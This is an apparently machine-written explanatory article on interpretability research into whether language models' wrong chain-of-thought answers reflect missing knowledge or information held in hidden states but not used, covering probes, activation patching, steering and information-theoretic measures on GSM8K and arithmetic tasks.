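# Whether wrong chain-of-thought answers reflect missing information or a failure to use information the model already holds

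## What it means for a model to hold an answer it does not give

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer, and on some tasks this reasoning greatly improves accuracy. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. The model answered 9% of the problems correctly when it gave only an answer and 85% when it reasoned step by step.

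That leaves 15% of the problems wrong. The model may have had neither the answer nor the means to reach it. Alternatively, its internal computations may have contained the answer, or something the answer depends on, but the final text did not reflect it. More training or a search engine can supply missing information, but Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* that neither is enough when the evidence is already available to the model and fails to reach the output. Telling these cases apart requires a way to examine the computation and a stricter definition of "contained" than first seems necessary.

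### Hidden states and the tools for examining them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their results to the list and leave the old contents in the sum. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, and leaving aside a normalisation step, layer ℓ computes

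h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

A hidden state is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the top layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then selects one, either by taking the most likely or by drawing at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Everything the model has written so far is therefore input for the next token. A trace is the whole chain of thought from one attempt at a problem, and each token in it is computed from earlier hidden states and affects later ones.

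Researchers read hidden states with probes, which are small classifiers or regressions trained to predict something, such as the correct answer, from the numbers in the state. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a prediction. The usual score for yes-or-no predictions is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A good score on questions outside the training set shows that the states contain a pattern that correlates with the answer, but not whether the model uses that pattern.

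To test whether a model uses information in its hidden states, researchers have to change those states. In activation patching, they save a hidden state from one run of the model, substitute it for a hidden state in another run, and let the second run continue. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the hidden states, or remove one, while the model generates. Barez and colleagues use the word "feature" only for structures whose activity predicts a concept and which, when altered, change the behaviour connected with it. They caution that even a direction that meets both conditions may be only one of several representations of the same concept.

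### Four things a hidden state might hold

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, which brings in $18. Suppose a model gets this wrong and a researcher finds something relevant in the hidden states of the failed trace. It could be the final answer, 18, or an intermediate result, the 9 eggs left to sell, which only has to be multiplied by the price. It could also be a correct reading of the problem (subtracting the eggs Janet keeps, then multiplying by the price) with no number worked out.

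A signal that the attempt is failing differs from a held answer because it marks the model's answer as probably wrong but need not contain any information about the right one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states early in the reasoning separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Across different questions, these states added little to a baseline that already included question difficulty.

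*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) reports that hidden states from wrong chains can lead a second run to the right answer, and describes what those states carry as "task-solving information". That phrase could cover the final answer, an intermediate result or a plan for solving the problem. The model would have finished the problem and then given a different answer only if the states carried the final answer.

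### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues give the idea of "present but not used" a mathematical form. Their prompts assign values to named keys, continue with filler text, and then request the value of one key. Let V be the correct value, W the prompt, H the hidden state at the readout position (the point where the model is about to answer) and Y the candidate value that the model favours. Each depends on the one before:

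V → W → H → Y

The measure is mutual information. I(V;X) is the uncertainty about V before seeing X, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Karim and colleagues call I(V;H) the available information and I(V;Y) the used information, and their ratio is the routing efficiency:

η = I(V;Y) / I(V;H)

Take 50 equally likely values. The initial uncertainty is log₂ 50, about 5.64 bits. If the hidden state settles the value completely, all 5.64 bits are available. Now let the model answer correctly half the time and spread its errors evenly over the other 49 values. With M candidates and an error rate ε, the used information is then

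I(V;Y) = log₂ M − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1)

where h(ε) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands on "error" with probability ε. Here this gives 5.64 − 1 − 2.81, or about 1.84 bits, and a routing efficiency of roughly one third. If the errors follow a pattern, the used information is higher than the formula gives. For equally likely values the expression is thus a lower bound (an application of Fano's inequality), and researchers can compute it from error rates alone.

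The ratio cannot exceed 1 because Y is a function of H. By the data-processing inequality, no operation on a signal can increase the information it carries about something else, so Y can carry no more information about V than H does. This argument requires H to be the hidden state at the readout position. A state from the middle of a trace does not by itself determine what the model writes two hundred tokens later, because the later tokens also draw on other positions.

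The definition measures information regardless of correctness, so a model that always gave the next value on the list after the right one would score η = 1 despite never answering correctly. The definition also depends on counting only the chosen answer as output. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the complete set of next-token probabilities almost surely identifies the entire prompt, so if those probabilities counted as output, any information the prompt contains about V would count as "used".

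Karim and colleagues also give a practical test. A probe cannot extract more information than the hidden state contains, so if its predictions carry more information about V than the model's own answers do, I(V;H) must be larger than I(V;Y). This shows that the gap exists without an exact estimate of either quantity. The logic is sound, but for reasoning problems the gap can be found without a probe.

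### Why the prompt "17 + 25" already contains 42

The difficulty appears even when a model adds two-digit numbers, such as 17 + 25, with total V. The prompt determines V, and the model's hidden states determine the prompt, so the hidden states also determine V. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in standard language models, two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. Billions of comparisons across six models found no two prompts with the same hidden state. The proof has exceptions, such as models with deliberately coarse rounding or two tokens that start with identical lists of numbers, and it assumes real numbers where computers use finite precision. These limits hardly matter here.

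I(V;H) is therefore at its maximum before the model has added anything. The result of Nikolaou and colleagues also holds at random initialisation, so even an untrained network has complete information about 42 in this sense. Routing efficiency then reduces to I(V;Y) divided by a constant, so it measures how informative the model's answers are and does not measure anything about the hidden state.

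Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, found the same problem with grammar. They showed that if every sentence has its own representation, the representations carry exactly as much information about parts of speech, for example, as the sentences do. Looking for more is therefore pointless, and measuring information cannot distinguish a probe that finds structure from one that learns the task. They suggested that researchers care about how easily a reader of the representation can extract the information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes a similar point about prompts, that the hidden states allow only one correct reconstruction and the hard part is computing it.

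The task used by Karim and colleagues partly hides the problem, because the correct value is a word in the prompt and the model only has to find it. The answer to a reasoning problem usually doesn't appear anywhere until someone works it out.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) fixes the definition by making it depend on the observer. In its example of an encrypted message, an adversary with unlimited computing power can recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions carry equal Shannon information about the sender's plans. But the encrypted version is almost useless to anyone with realistic computing power.

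The theory starts with a family F of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes. Each predictor f assigns a probability to every value of V, either from X or with no input. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest average surprise that any member achieves:

U_F(V | X) = the minimum, over f in F, of the average of −log f(V | X)

Usable information is the reduction that X brings:

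I_F(X → V) = U_F(V) − U_F(V | X)

If F includes every possible function, this measure equals Shannon information. If F is restricted, computation can increase the measure, as decryption does for the message. This violates no theorem, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, as *Data Checklist* (2024) notes for the same measure. For example, when a model works out that 17 + 25 is 42, the Shannon information about the total stays the same, but the information that a simple reader can extract increases.

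A drawback of measuring available information with a limited family of probes is that the routing efficiency can exceed 1. A linear probe on a middle layer may find less information than the model's answer reveals, because later layers do more computation.

A simple probe can also compute an answer that the model has not computed. Suppose that a hidden state encodes 17 along one direction and 25 along another, and that the model has not added them. A linear regression with equal weights on the two directions will return 42, but the probe has done the addition. A linear classifier can do the same by giving each candidate total s the score s(a + b) − s²/2, where a and b are the two numbers, since this score is highest when s equals a + b. Neither method yields 17 × 25 from the same two directions. So recovering a product with a linear probe is better evidence that the model has multiplied than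 recovering a sum is that it has added.

Saying that a model "held the answer" is incomplete without naming a test procedure. The answer is decodable if a stated family of probes, trained on other questions, recovers it. It is reachable if the model arrives at it after a stated patch, steering direction or number of fresh attempts, within a stated token limit. The model uses it if altering the representation changes the output to match. An answer can be reachable without being decodable beforehand, because the model has yet to work it out. An answer can also be decodable but not reached by repeated sampling. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found factual questions on which a probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

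Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method. It is the share of pairs, each with one correct answer and one plausible wrong one, in which the correct answer scores higher. Most of the literature is less explicit, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) observes that the literature has no clear conditions for attributing knowledge to a model.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

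When a model gives a wrong answer and an experiment seems to recover the right one, there are four possible explanations. The first is missing information, where the model has neither the answer nor the means to reach it. If so, the experiment should recover the right answer no more often than guessing would, and supplying the missing fact or method should correct the model's answer.

Non-use is the claim that the model's hidden states represent the correct answer, or a result it depends on, but that this information does not determine the output. It predicts that probes can recover the information from the attempts the model got wrong. Patching in a state that holds the final answer should make the model give that answer immediately, without further working, while patching in one that holds an intermediate result should leave the model only a short calculation to finish.

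The recomputation account holds that the intervention makes the model solve the problem again, and that the right answer was not present in the original run. If so, success should depend on how much room the model has to write. Mehrafarin and Konstas report results that hint at this. After they rotated a single hidden state, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 3 tokens per question on simple true-or-false expressions but 39 on GSM8K, where it set out the arithmetic in short lines. A sharper test would move a hidden state from a run on 17 + 25 into a run on 31 + 12. If the model then output 43, the answer to the second sum, that would be evidence against a stored answer. An output of 42 would be harder to interpret, because the state identifies its original prompt and the model might have redone the first sum.

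The last possibility is a measurement artefact, in which the probe or the search supplies the apparent information, as in the addition example above. A language model used to read another model's hidden states can also supply the information itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states with an ordinary model that saw only the original text. With Llama, both averaged 64% correct on factual questions. Search can also find correct answers by chance. If each try independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching the answer key, a researcher who tries 3,000 interventions on one problem and counts a single match as recovery will find a "recovery" 95% of the time.

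There are controls for most of these problems. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on arbitrary labels that only the probe itself could learn, and trusting it more when it does well on the real task and badly on the arbitrary one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish, recommends running the whole analysis on a network with random weights. It reports that a simple probe on a randomised language model predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

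| Explanation | Probe on wrong attempts | Patching or steering | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | No better than controls | No better than random vectors | Right only at the rate of guessing |
| Non-use | Recovers the answer or an intermediate result, above controls | Right answer with little or no new working | Could go either way |
| Recomputation | Finds no answer before the new working begins | Right answer only with room to write | Often right |
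| Measurement artefact | Equally good on arbitrary labels, a random network or the question text | Equally good with unrelated vectors, or a product of many tries | No prediction |

The two explanations, non-use and recomputation, can both be true. A state might contain a correct plan that the model failed to follow in the original run, and a patch might then make the model follow that plan and recompute the answer.

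For many errors, a model's ability to solve a problem is probably better described by a probability p than as something the model either has or lacks. Models usually sample their tokens at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. With p = 0.3, it will fail seven times in ten on average, yet ten independent attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time. A single wrong trace is weak evidence that the model cannot solve the problem, because it is only about 1.4 times as likely with p = 0 as with p = 0.3. Ten failures in a row are about 35 times as likely. An intervention that raises p from 0.3 to 0.8 makes an already possible success more likely, and it need not uncover a finished answer to do so.

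## Transplanting hidden states from wrong chains of thought

Activation patching has produced the most striking evidence that a wrong chain of thought can contain something useful. In a study first posted in April 2026 and since revised, Mehrafarin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason through the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. They then transplanted hidden states from these chains into new runs on the same problems, with the model prompted to answer immediately. On nearly every problem, at least one transplant led to the right answer, even when the original chain had gone wrong.

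### The procedure

The experiment uses two runs of one model on the same question. In the source run, the researchers tell the model to reason step by step, and they save the hidden states of every token in the chain at every other layer and at the last layer. In the target run, they tell the model to give only the final numeric result.

A patch overwrites one hidden state in the target run. For a source token i and a layer ℓ, it replaces the state at the last position of the prompt, from which the model is about to predict its first word, with the state saved from the chain:

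h_target(ℓ) ← h_source,i(ℓ)

The layers above ℓ process the new state, and the model picks its first token and then generates normally. It always takes the most likely next token, so the same patch gives the same output. The researchers count a patch as a success if the last number in the output is the correct answer. They repeat this for every token in the chain and every saved layer.

Mehrafarin and colleagues chose to patch the last prompt position after patches there scored highest in a pilot on 64 questions. The score was the proportional fall in the probability of the model's original answer, (p − p′)/p, where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the patch. A fall from 0.90 to 0.05, for example, scores 0.94. The score doesn't measure movement towards the right answer, so the pilot shows only where a patch most disrupts the original answer.

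The patch leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, so every token the target run generates can still draw on the full question, and the model always has the information it needs to solve the problem from scratch. The patch also goes into a new run rather than the failed trace, so a success doesn't show that the same state could have corrected the original trace. To test that, researchers have to patch a wrong trace while the model is still writing it.

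### Results for correct and wrong chains

Llama answered 84.6% of the questions correctly with a chain of thought and 8.7% without one. Counting a question as correct if any patch succeeded raises its accuracy to 99.5%. For Qwen the three figures are 89.2%, 19.8% and 99.7%. Only six of Llama's wrong chains had no successful patch at any token or layer. An appendix gives the total as 211 wrong chains, so the other 205 each contained at least one state that led the target run to the right answer. That total implies an accuracy of 84.0%, slightly below the reported 84.6%.

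The share of patches that succeed varies widely between questions, with a median of 8.1% and a mean of 12.6% for wrong chains. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong chain, the correct one had the higher share about 82% of the time. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that states sufficient for the right answer do arise in failing runs, but more sparsely and less consistently than in correct ones.

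Question difficulty could produce the same pattern. A model's chains fail mostly on questions that are harder for it, so a patched run that starts the problem over would also fail more often on those questions, whatever the transplanted state contained. Comparing a correct and a wrong chain on the same question would separate the two explanations, but this experiment has only one chain per question because the model always picks the most likely token.

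### One success in thousands of tries

Llama's chains of thought on GSM8K average 172 tokens, according to the follow-up study by Mehrafarin and Konstas. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so patching every other layer plus the last covers 17. That gives about 172 × 17 = 2,924 patches per question, and the 99.5% recovery figure includes every question for which at least one patch works.

Suppose first that the patches are independent and that each succeeds with probability q. The chance of at least one success is

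P = 1 − (1 − q)^2924

P reaches 97.2% (205 out of 211) when q is only about 0.0012, so an intervention that worked once in 820 tries would "recover" 97% of the wrong chains.

The observed rate is far higher than that. At the median success rate of 8.1%, roughly 237 of a wrong chain's 2,924 patches succeed, which rules out the simplest objection, that a few lucky patches explain the result. But the patches are not independent. Neighbouring tokens often have similar hidden states, and a state changes gradually from one layer to the next, so a hundred successful patches may all trigger much the same output. Nobody knows how many independent tries the 2,924 patches amount to, but at that rate even 42 would give a 97% chance of at least one success. The near-perfect recovery rate therefore adds almost no information beyond the success rate of individual patches, which is the result that needs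 explaining.

The "at least one" criterion is so lenient that even noise can meet it. About 4% of patches made Llama write what the researchers classify as noise, mostly stray symbols and repeated tokens. Only 3% of these outputs counted as correct, presumably because the last number in them happened to match the answer. Yet 29% of all questions had at least one noise output that counted as correct.

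The success rate of individual patches is a fairer summary. At Llama's best layer, about a third of patches succeeded, which is better than the model's accuracy when it answered directly without a patch (8.7%) but much worse than its accuracy with a chain of thought (84.6%).

### Which states succeed

The successful states don't cluster where the model calculates or late in the chain, although they should do both if a failed chain contained a finished answer.

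Mehrafarin and colleagues labelled each token in the chains by its role, using rules and a grammar parser that they acknowledge sometimes misclassify tokens. In Llama, states at verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time and states at entities, such as "Janet" or "ducks", 36.1%. States at the results of calculations, such as the 13 in 16 − 3 = 13, succeeded 19.2% of the time, and states at the numbers going into a calculation 13.2%. The gap was wider in Qwen, at 47.4% for verbs and 11.9% for results. States at numbers outside any calculation succeeded more often than those at numbers within one, at 32.3% in Llama, which the researchers attribute to how often these numbers appear alongside the final answer.

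Position matters in a similar way. In Llama's chains, 33.6% of patches succeeded in the first quarter and 22.0% in the last. The model has usually done little or none of the arithmetic by the first quarter. It could have worked out the answer silently, but Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* that hidden states during a chain look only a short way ahead. The early states are therefore probably more likely to carry a correct reading of the question than an answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues suggest something similar, that later tokens mainly elaborate on information the model encoded at the start.

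The results by layer suggest a simpler possibility, which is that the transplant helps by changing the first token of the output. In Llama, success was lowest in the early layers, at 19.6% on average, and peaked at layer 17 with 32.7%. In Qwen it peaked at layer 28, the last layer, with 35.3%. No later layer processes a state transplanted there, so the model converts it directly into the first token of its output. Later tokens attend to what the layers computed before the patch, so the transplant affects them only through that first token. A patch at the last layer therefore amounts to typing one word from the chain and letting the model continue. That word cannot contain the solution unless it is the answer or the beginning of it, yet no other layer of Qwen had a higher success rate.

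The published examples fit this reading. Mehrafarin and colleagues give ten cases in which Llama's chain of thought was wrong and a patch led to the right answer. In five of them, the patched run opens with the word whose state they transplanted ("increases", "find", "Rate", "need" and "splitting"). The saved states seem to be taken just before the model wrote the word. That would also explain much of the pattern across token roles. A state that leads to a verb makes the target run start a sentence, which often turns into a solution, while a state that leads to a number makes it print a number and stop.

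A patch in the lower or middle layers can do more than determine the next word. Many layers still process the transplanted state, and later tokens can attend to the results, so the patch could pass on information about the problem. Llama's peak at layer 17 could reflect this.

### What the patched runs write

The clearest evidence about a stored answer is what the model writes after a patch. A stored final answer should come out at once, especially as the target run's instructions demand exactly that. Mehrafarin and colleagues sorted Llama's outputs into seven types:

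| Output after the patch | Share of patches from the first quarter of the chain | Share from the last quarter | Success rate | Questions with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 21.9% | 9.8% | 62.5% | 99.0% |
| Equations with little prose | 19.5% | 15.3% | 51.8% | 97.0% |
| One short step of reasoning | 8.6% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 94.2% |
| Bare answer, under 10 tokens | 32.9% | 48.6% | 10.8% | 92.7% |
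| Text without an answer | 7.1% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing | 6.3% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise | 3.7% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 29.2% |

The patched run was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave a bare answer. That is hardly better than the 8.7% Llama gets with the same instructions and no patch. The 10.8% and 8.7% figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is an average over patches and the second an average over questions. Still, a transplanted state seems to help very little when the model answers immediately.

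Multiplying each type's frequency by its success rate shows roughly where the successes come from. About five in six come from runs that wrote at least some working. Bare answers account for about one in eleven successes when the patch comes from the first quarter of the chain, and one in three when it comes from the last quarter. One would expect this increase even without any hidden answer, since most of the chains are correct and by the last quarter many already contain the answer, or nearly all of the calculation, in their text.

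The last column of the table is weaker evidence for the other side than it appears. It shows that at least one bare answer was correct on 92.7% of questions, but bare answers make up about 40% of all patches, or nearly 1,200 per question. If they were independent, a success rate of about 0.2% per answer would produce the same figure.

Mehrafarin and colleagues also conclude from the length of the outputs that a full written chain is not always necessary. When they counted only patched runs under 50 tokens, patches from each quarter of the chain still produced a correct answer for at least 94% of questions, whereas none of the ordinary chains was that short. They are probably right, since Llama can solve many GSM8K problems in two short equations. But their comparison is between the best of over 700 patches per question in each quarter and a single ordinary chain in a wordier style.

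The study offers some evidence that the content of the transplanted states matters. Among runs that wrote full reasoning, the success rate was 67.1% for states from the first quarter of the chain and 55.9% for states from the last quarter. States at numbers also led to worse reasoning than states at verbs, even when the model reasoned at full length in both cases. If the transplant only started the reasoning, these differences would need another explanation. They could come from the choice of questions, because not every question contributes equally to each group. It could also be that a state taken just before a number leads the model to open its reasoning with that number, which may be a poor start.

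### George's pears and James's candles

In one of the ten examples, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the question is how many fruits he has in total. Llama correctly wrote that the pears are 145% of 200, but then wrote 145% as 0.145, got 29 pears and answered 229. The successful patch took the layer 13 state at the word "find", the 86th token of the chain. In the target run, the model then began with "find the number of pears George has". It calculated 45% of 200 as 0.45 × 200 = 90, added this to 200 to get 290 pears, and added the 200 bananas to get the correct total of 490.

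Llama could have produced this output without a stored answer, because it writes down every intermediate result before using it. It also works out the extra 45% and adds it on, which avoids converting 145% into a decimal, the step where the failed chain went wrong. The transplanted state may have carried a plan for this method, or it may just as well have carried little more than the word "find", after which Llama solved a fairly easy problem in the ordinary way.

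In another example, James buys birthday candles for his two sons. One is 12 and the other is 4 years younger, and a pack of 5 candles costs $3. The sons need 12 + 8 = 20 candles, or four packs for $12. The chain of thought used the number of sons as the number of candles and arrived at $6. After the layer 3 hidden state at the word "pack" was patched into the target run, the run produced only "12."

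This looks much more like an answer the model already held, since the model shows no working. But 12 is also the age of the older son, so the model could have copied it from the question, which contains five numbers (2, 12, 4, 5 and 3). With hundreds of bare answers for each question, some patch was likely to produce 12 this way. The hidden answer is also doubtful because the state comes from after only three layers, when it has gone through very little processing. Counting how often the patches on this question produced 2, 3, 4 or 5 would help to test this. If 12 were no more common than the other numbers, the result would be a coincidence.

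In a third case, the failed chain contained the right answer. The question was how many additional hours a plane that covers 1,200 miles in 3 hours needs to fly an additional 2,000 miles. The chain correctly calculated 2,000 / 400 = 5 hours, then misread "additional", subtracted the first 3 hours and answered 2. The model had the right answer but did not give it, which is clear from reading the chain, without any patching. The successful patch used a state from the 27th token, at the word "Rate", and the target run calculated both the speed and the time again.

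### Solving the problem a second time

The recomputation account explains most of these findings. The direct-answer prompt normally leads Llama to print a number immediately, and this number is usually wrong if the problem takes several steps. The patch changes the first word, and once the output begins with "find" or "Rate", the most likely continuation is an explanation, even though the instructions forbid one. The question is still in the prompt, so the model can take the quantities from it and write out the steps, using each result in the next. Because the new text differs from the failed chain, it doesn't necessarily repeat the same mistake.

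On this account, the failed chain provides a starting point for another attempt. Its states need not contain the answer, and the model's ability to solve the problem appears only in the new attempt. The account predicts that success depends on the model writing out that attempt, that states from verbs work better than states from numbers, and that states from before the arithmetic work at least as well as later ones. The transplant results match all three predictions.

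There is also direct evidence that an intervention can start reasoning without carrying any information about the problem. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for what differs inside a model when it is told to reason rather than answer directly. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. On 1,000 training questions from GSM8K, they compared each feature's activity under the two prompts at the first step of generation. They then tested the features that differed most, one at a time, and kept those that improved the answers.

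For Llama 3.1 8B they settled on a single feature at layer 19. To steer with it, they raised its input a (its value before the autoencoder's activation function) by a multiple of its usual size,

a ← a + α · average of |a|

with α = 15, and added the resulting change to the model's hidden state. They did this only once, when the model was about to write its first token. Under a direct-answer prompt, accuracy on the GSM8K test questions went up from 24.5% to 73.3%, against 79.3% with a prompt that asked for reasoning. The average output grew from 17 tokens to 83. (The direct prompt differs from the one used by Mehrafarin and colleagues, and so does the accuracy without steering.)

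The researchers steered the same feature for every question, so it cannot hold details such as the number of George's pears or the price of James's candles. Steering it still closed most of the gap between answering directly and reasoning. The change in the first word also matches the account above. In one example, steering changed the most likely first token from symbols and numbers such as "$", "16" and "12" to "Let", as in "Let's".

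When He and colleagues steered random features from the same layer instead, they got 26.1% on average over ten runs, so steering an arbitrary feature does not start the reasoning. Steering the original feature at a later step had far less effect. In 200 GSM8K samples, the feature was more active under the reasoning prompt than under the direct one, though the correlation was weak (0.14). Among the reasoned answers, its activity had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.02). The researchers describe the feature as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode, and it appears to have little to do with how well the model reasons.

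On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which step-by-step prompting didn't help Llama either, steering barely changed accuracy (28.2%, compared with 28.7% without it). Triggering reasoning helps with problems that the model can solve by writing out steps, but it cannot supply missing knowledge. Length alone doesn't explain the gains. Suppressing 25 reasoning-related features in Qwen3-4B while it was reasoning lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its outputs became slightly longer.

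These results show that recomputation can produce gains as large as those from most patches, but not that it explains every recovery of a wrong chain. He and colleagues report accuracy over all test questions rather than only those on which ordinary reasoning had failed, which are the ones at issue.

### Evidence for information specific to the question

The best argument against a purely general trigger comes from the follow-up by Mehrafarin and Konstas. They sorted the states in each chain at one late layer into those whose patch led to the correct answer and those whose patch didn't. From the average of the successful states, c⁺, and the average of the failed ones, c⁻, they built a direction for each question,

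d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

and rotated the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt to point along it. On GSM8K this raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 86%. When they averaged the directions over all GSM8K questions and used the result for every question, accuracy reached only 32%. For Qwen the corresponding figures are 20%, 83% and 44%.

If the states only prompted the model to start reasoning, the shared direction should work about as well as the individual ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that each direction is specific to its question, and their results support this. But that specificity need not come from knowledge of the answer in the chain, because the answer key was used to build each direction. At this layer, there were on average 172 patches to try from a Llama chain per question, and for 97% of GSM8K questions, at least one worked. The researchers used the correct answers to identify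 the patches that worked, then steered the model towards their average. Generation is deterministic, so a state close to those that worked is likely to produce a similar output. The 86% accuracy may therefore largely reproduce successes that the search had already found.

The problem is worse for questions with few possible answers. Across 25 tasks, the directions gave the correct answer on 64% of the questions that Llama had got wrong both with and without a chain. Many of these tasks are multiple choice or have only two options. If the correct answer is "True", the researchers label a state as successful whenever it makes the model say "True", and the average of those states may only push the model towards that word. The directions reached 100% accuracy on true-or-false expressions, which have very short outputs. GSM8K is less prone to this problem because its answers are numbers.

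Two other results from the follow-up fit recomputation better than a stored answer. A linear probe separated successful states from failed ones on GSM8K questions outside its training set, with an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama, and the states' position in the chain did not fully explain the separation. Because different questions have different answers, the successful states must share something other than the answers themselves, possibly a tendency to begin a calculation. The researchers also rotated the state fully towards the successful average at every token the model wrote, not just before the first, and accuracy across the 25 tasks fell to 6%. They explain that one change at the start is enough for the model to "compute the answer itself", and that further changes override the computation. This explanation describes recomputation, which is a weaker claim than the one in the first study's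 title, that the solution "hides in the hidden states".

It is still unclear why the shared direction is weak when a single feature brought Llama to 73.3% in the experiments of He and colleagues. The layer may be part of the reason. Mehrafarin and Konstas intervened at layer 29 of 32, where a hidden state is close to becoming a particular word, and averaging over hundreds of questions may blend the different opening words into something that fits none of them. He and colleagues intervened earlier, at layer 19, and selected their feature because it improved accuracy. The individual directions may also encode a plan for each question, such as which quantities to combine first, and averaging would destroy it. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried to predict the directions from the direct-answer prompt alone, but accuracy stayed at the level of that prompt, which is consistent with both explanations.

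### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most informative missing control is a transplant from a different question. Researchers could take the hidden state at "find" from a chain about a train journey and put it into the direct-answer run about George's fruit, at the same layer. That state would have the same tendency to start a sentence but would contain no information about pears. If it worked as often as the state from George's own chain, there would be no reason to think that the states from the failed chain contained anything specific to his problem. If it worked much less often, the states from George's chain must contribute something more, most likely a plan or a correct reading of the question. Random vectors could not replace this test because they differ from real states in every respect, so their failure might only mean that the model cannot continue sensibly from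 noise.

A transplant at the last layer affects only the first word, so researchers could use an even simpler method. They could write "find" at the start of the model's answer and let it continue, without changing any hidden states.

A second gap is the comparison with ordinary attempts. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures (2026)* distinguishes problems that stay unsolved over many attempts from problems that a model solves on another try, and the transplant study doesn't report which kind its 211 wrong chains belong to. The comparison should give the model as many randomly sampled chains on each question as there were patches, or at least the same total number of tokens. It should also report the success rate per attempt, because with nearly 3,000 attempts, any method that occasionally works would solve close to 100% of the questions at least once. If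 ordinary new chains on these questions succeeded about 8% of the time, transplanting a state would be no better than sampling a new chain.

Researchers also need to choose the patch location in advance. They could select one layer and one position using a separate set of questions, then apply a single patch to each of the 211 failures. This would remove the thousands of tries and the use of the answer key, and allow a direct comparison with one new chain per question.

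## Decoding the correct value when the output is wrong

Patching starts a new run, in which the model could recompute the value, whereas a probe reads the hidden states of the failed run. If the probe recovers the correct value, that cannot be because the model recomputed it. However, the probe may have computed the value itself, which is a serious possibility in arithmetic.

### The true sum behind a wrong addition

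In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, sums such as 327 + 471 with totals below 1,000. They trained probes on the model's hidden state at the equals sign, just before it writes the total. Gemma handles numbers one digit at a time, so the probes were trained to predict only the hundreds digit, which comes first. The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong (about 1%), and all but one of these errors had the wrong hundreds digit.

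Because errors are rare, the researchers built a set of 800 sums, balanced between right and wrong answers, and kept 30% for testing. They trained some probes to predict the digit the model was about to write and others to predict the correct digit. Three of the four types of probe reached about 92% accuracy on the model's digit in the last layers, and over 90% on the correct digit.

Sun and colleagues don't give a separate accuracy for the sums that the model got wrong, but the overall figure implies a minimum. With half of the answers wrong,

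overall accuracy = ½ × (accuracy on right answers) + ½ × (accuracy on wrong answers)

Even a probe that was perfect on the model's right answers would need 80% accuracy on the wrong ones to reach 90% overall, so the probes must recover the true digit in most of the failures. A probe that only detected the digit the model was about to write would score close to 50%.

Many of these failures may be near misses. Only 16% of the wrong totals have the wrong ones digit, which looks like a problem with carrying. In the paper's example word problem, the model answers 2,745 instead of 2,645. If most wrong totals are off by one hundred, the probe only has to choose between neighbouring digits, and the model may have given the right digit almost as much probability as the wrong one. The study doesn't report how often the right digit was the model's second choice, which would be useful to know.

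The two probes can also serve as an error detector, which flags an answer when the predicted model digit differs from the predicted true digit. Most detectors, including one trained directly on right and wrong answers, were more than 90% accurate in the late layers. Sun and colleagues then took GSM8K word problems that need only addition, filled in new three-digit numbers and had Gemma write each step as an equation. Detectors trained on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these steps without further training.

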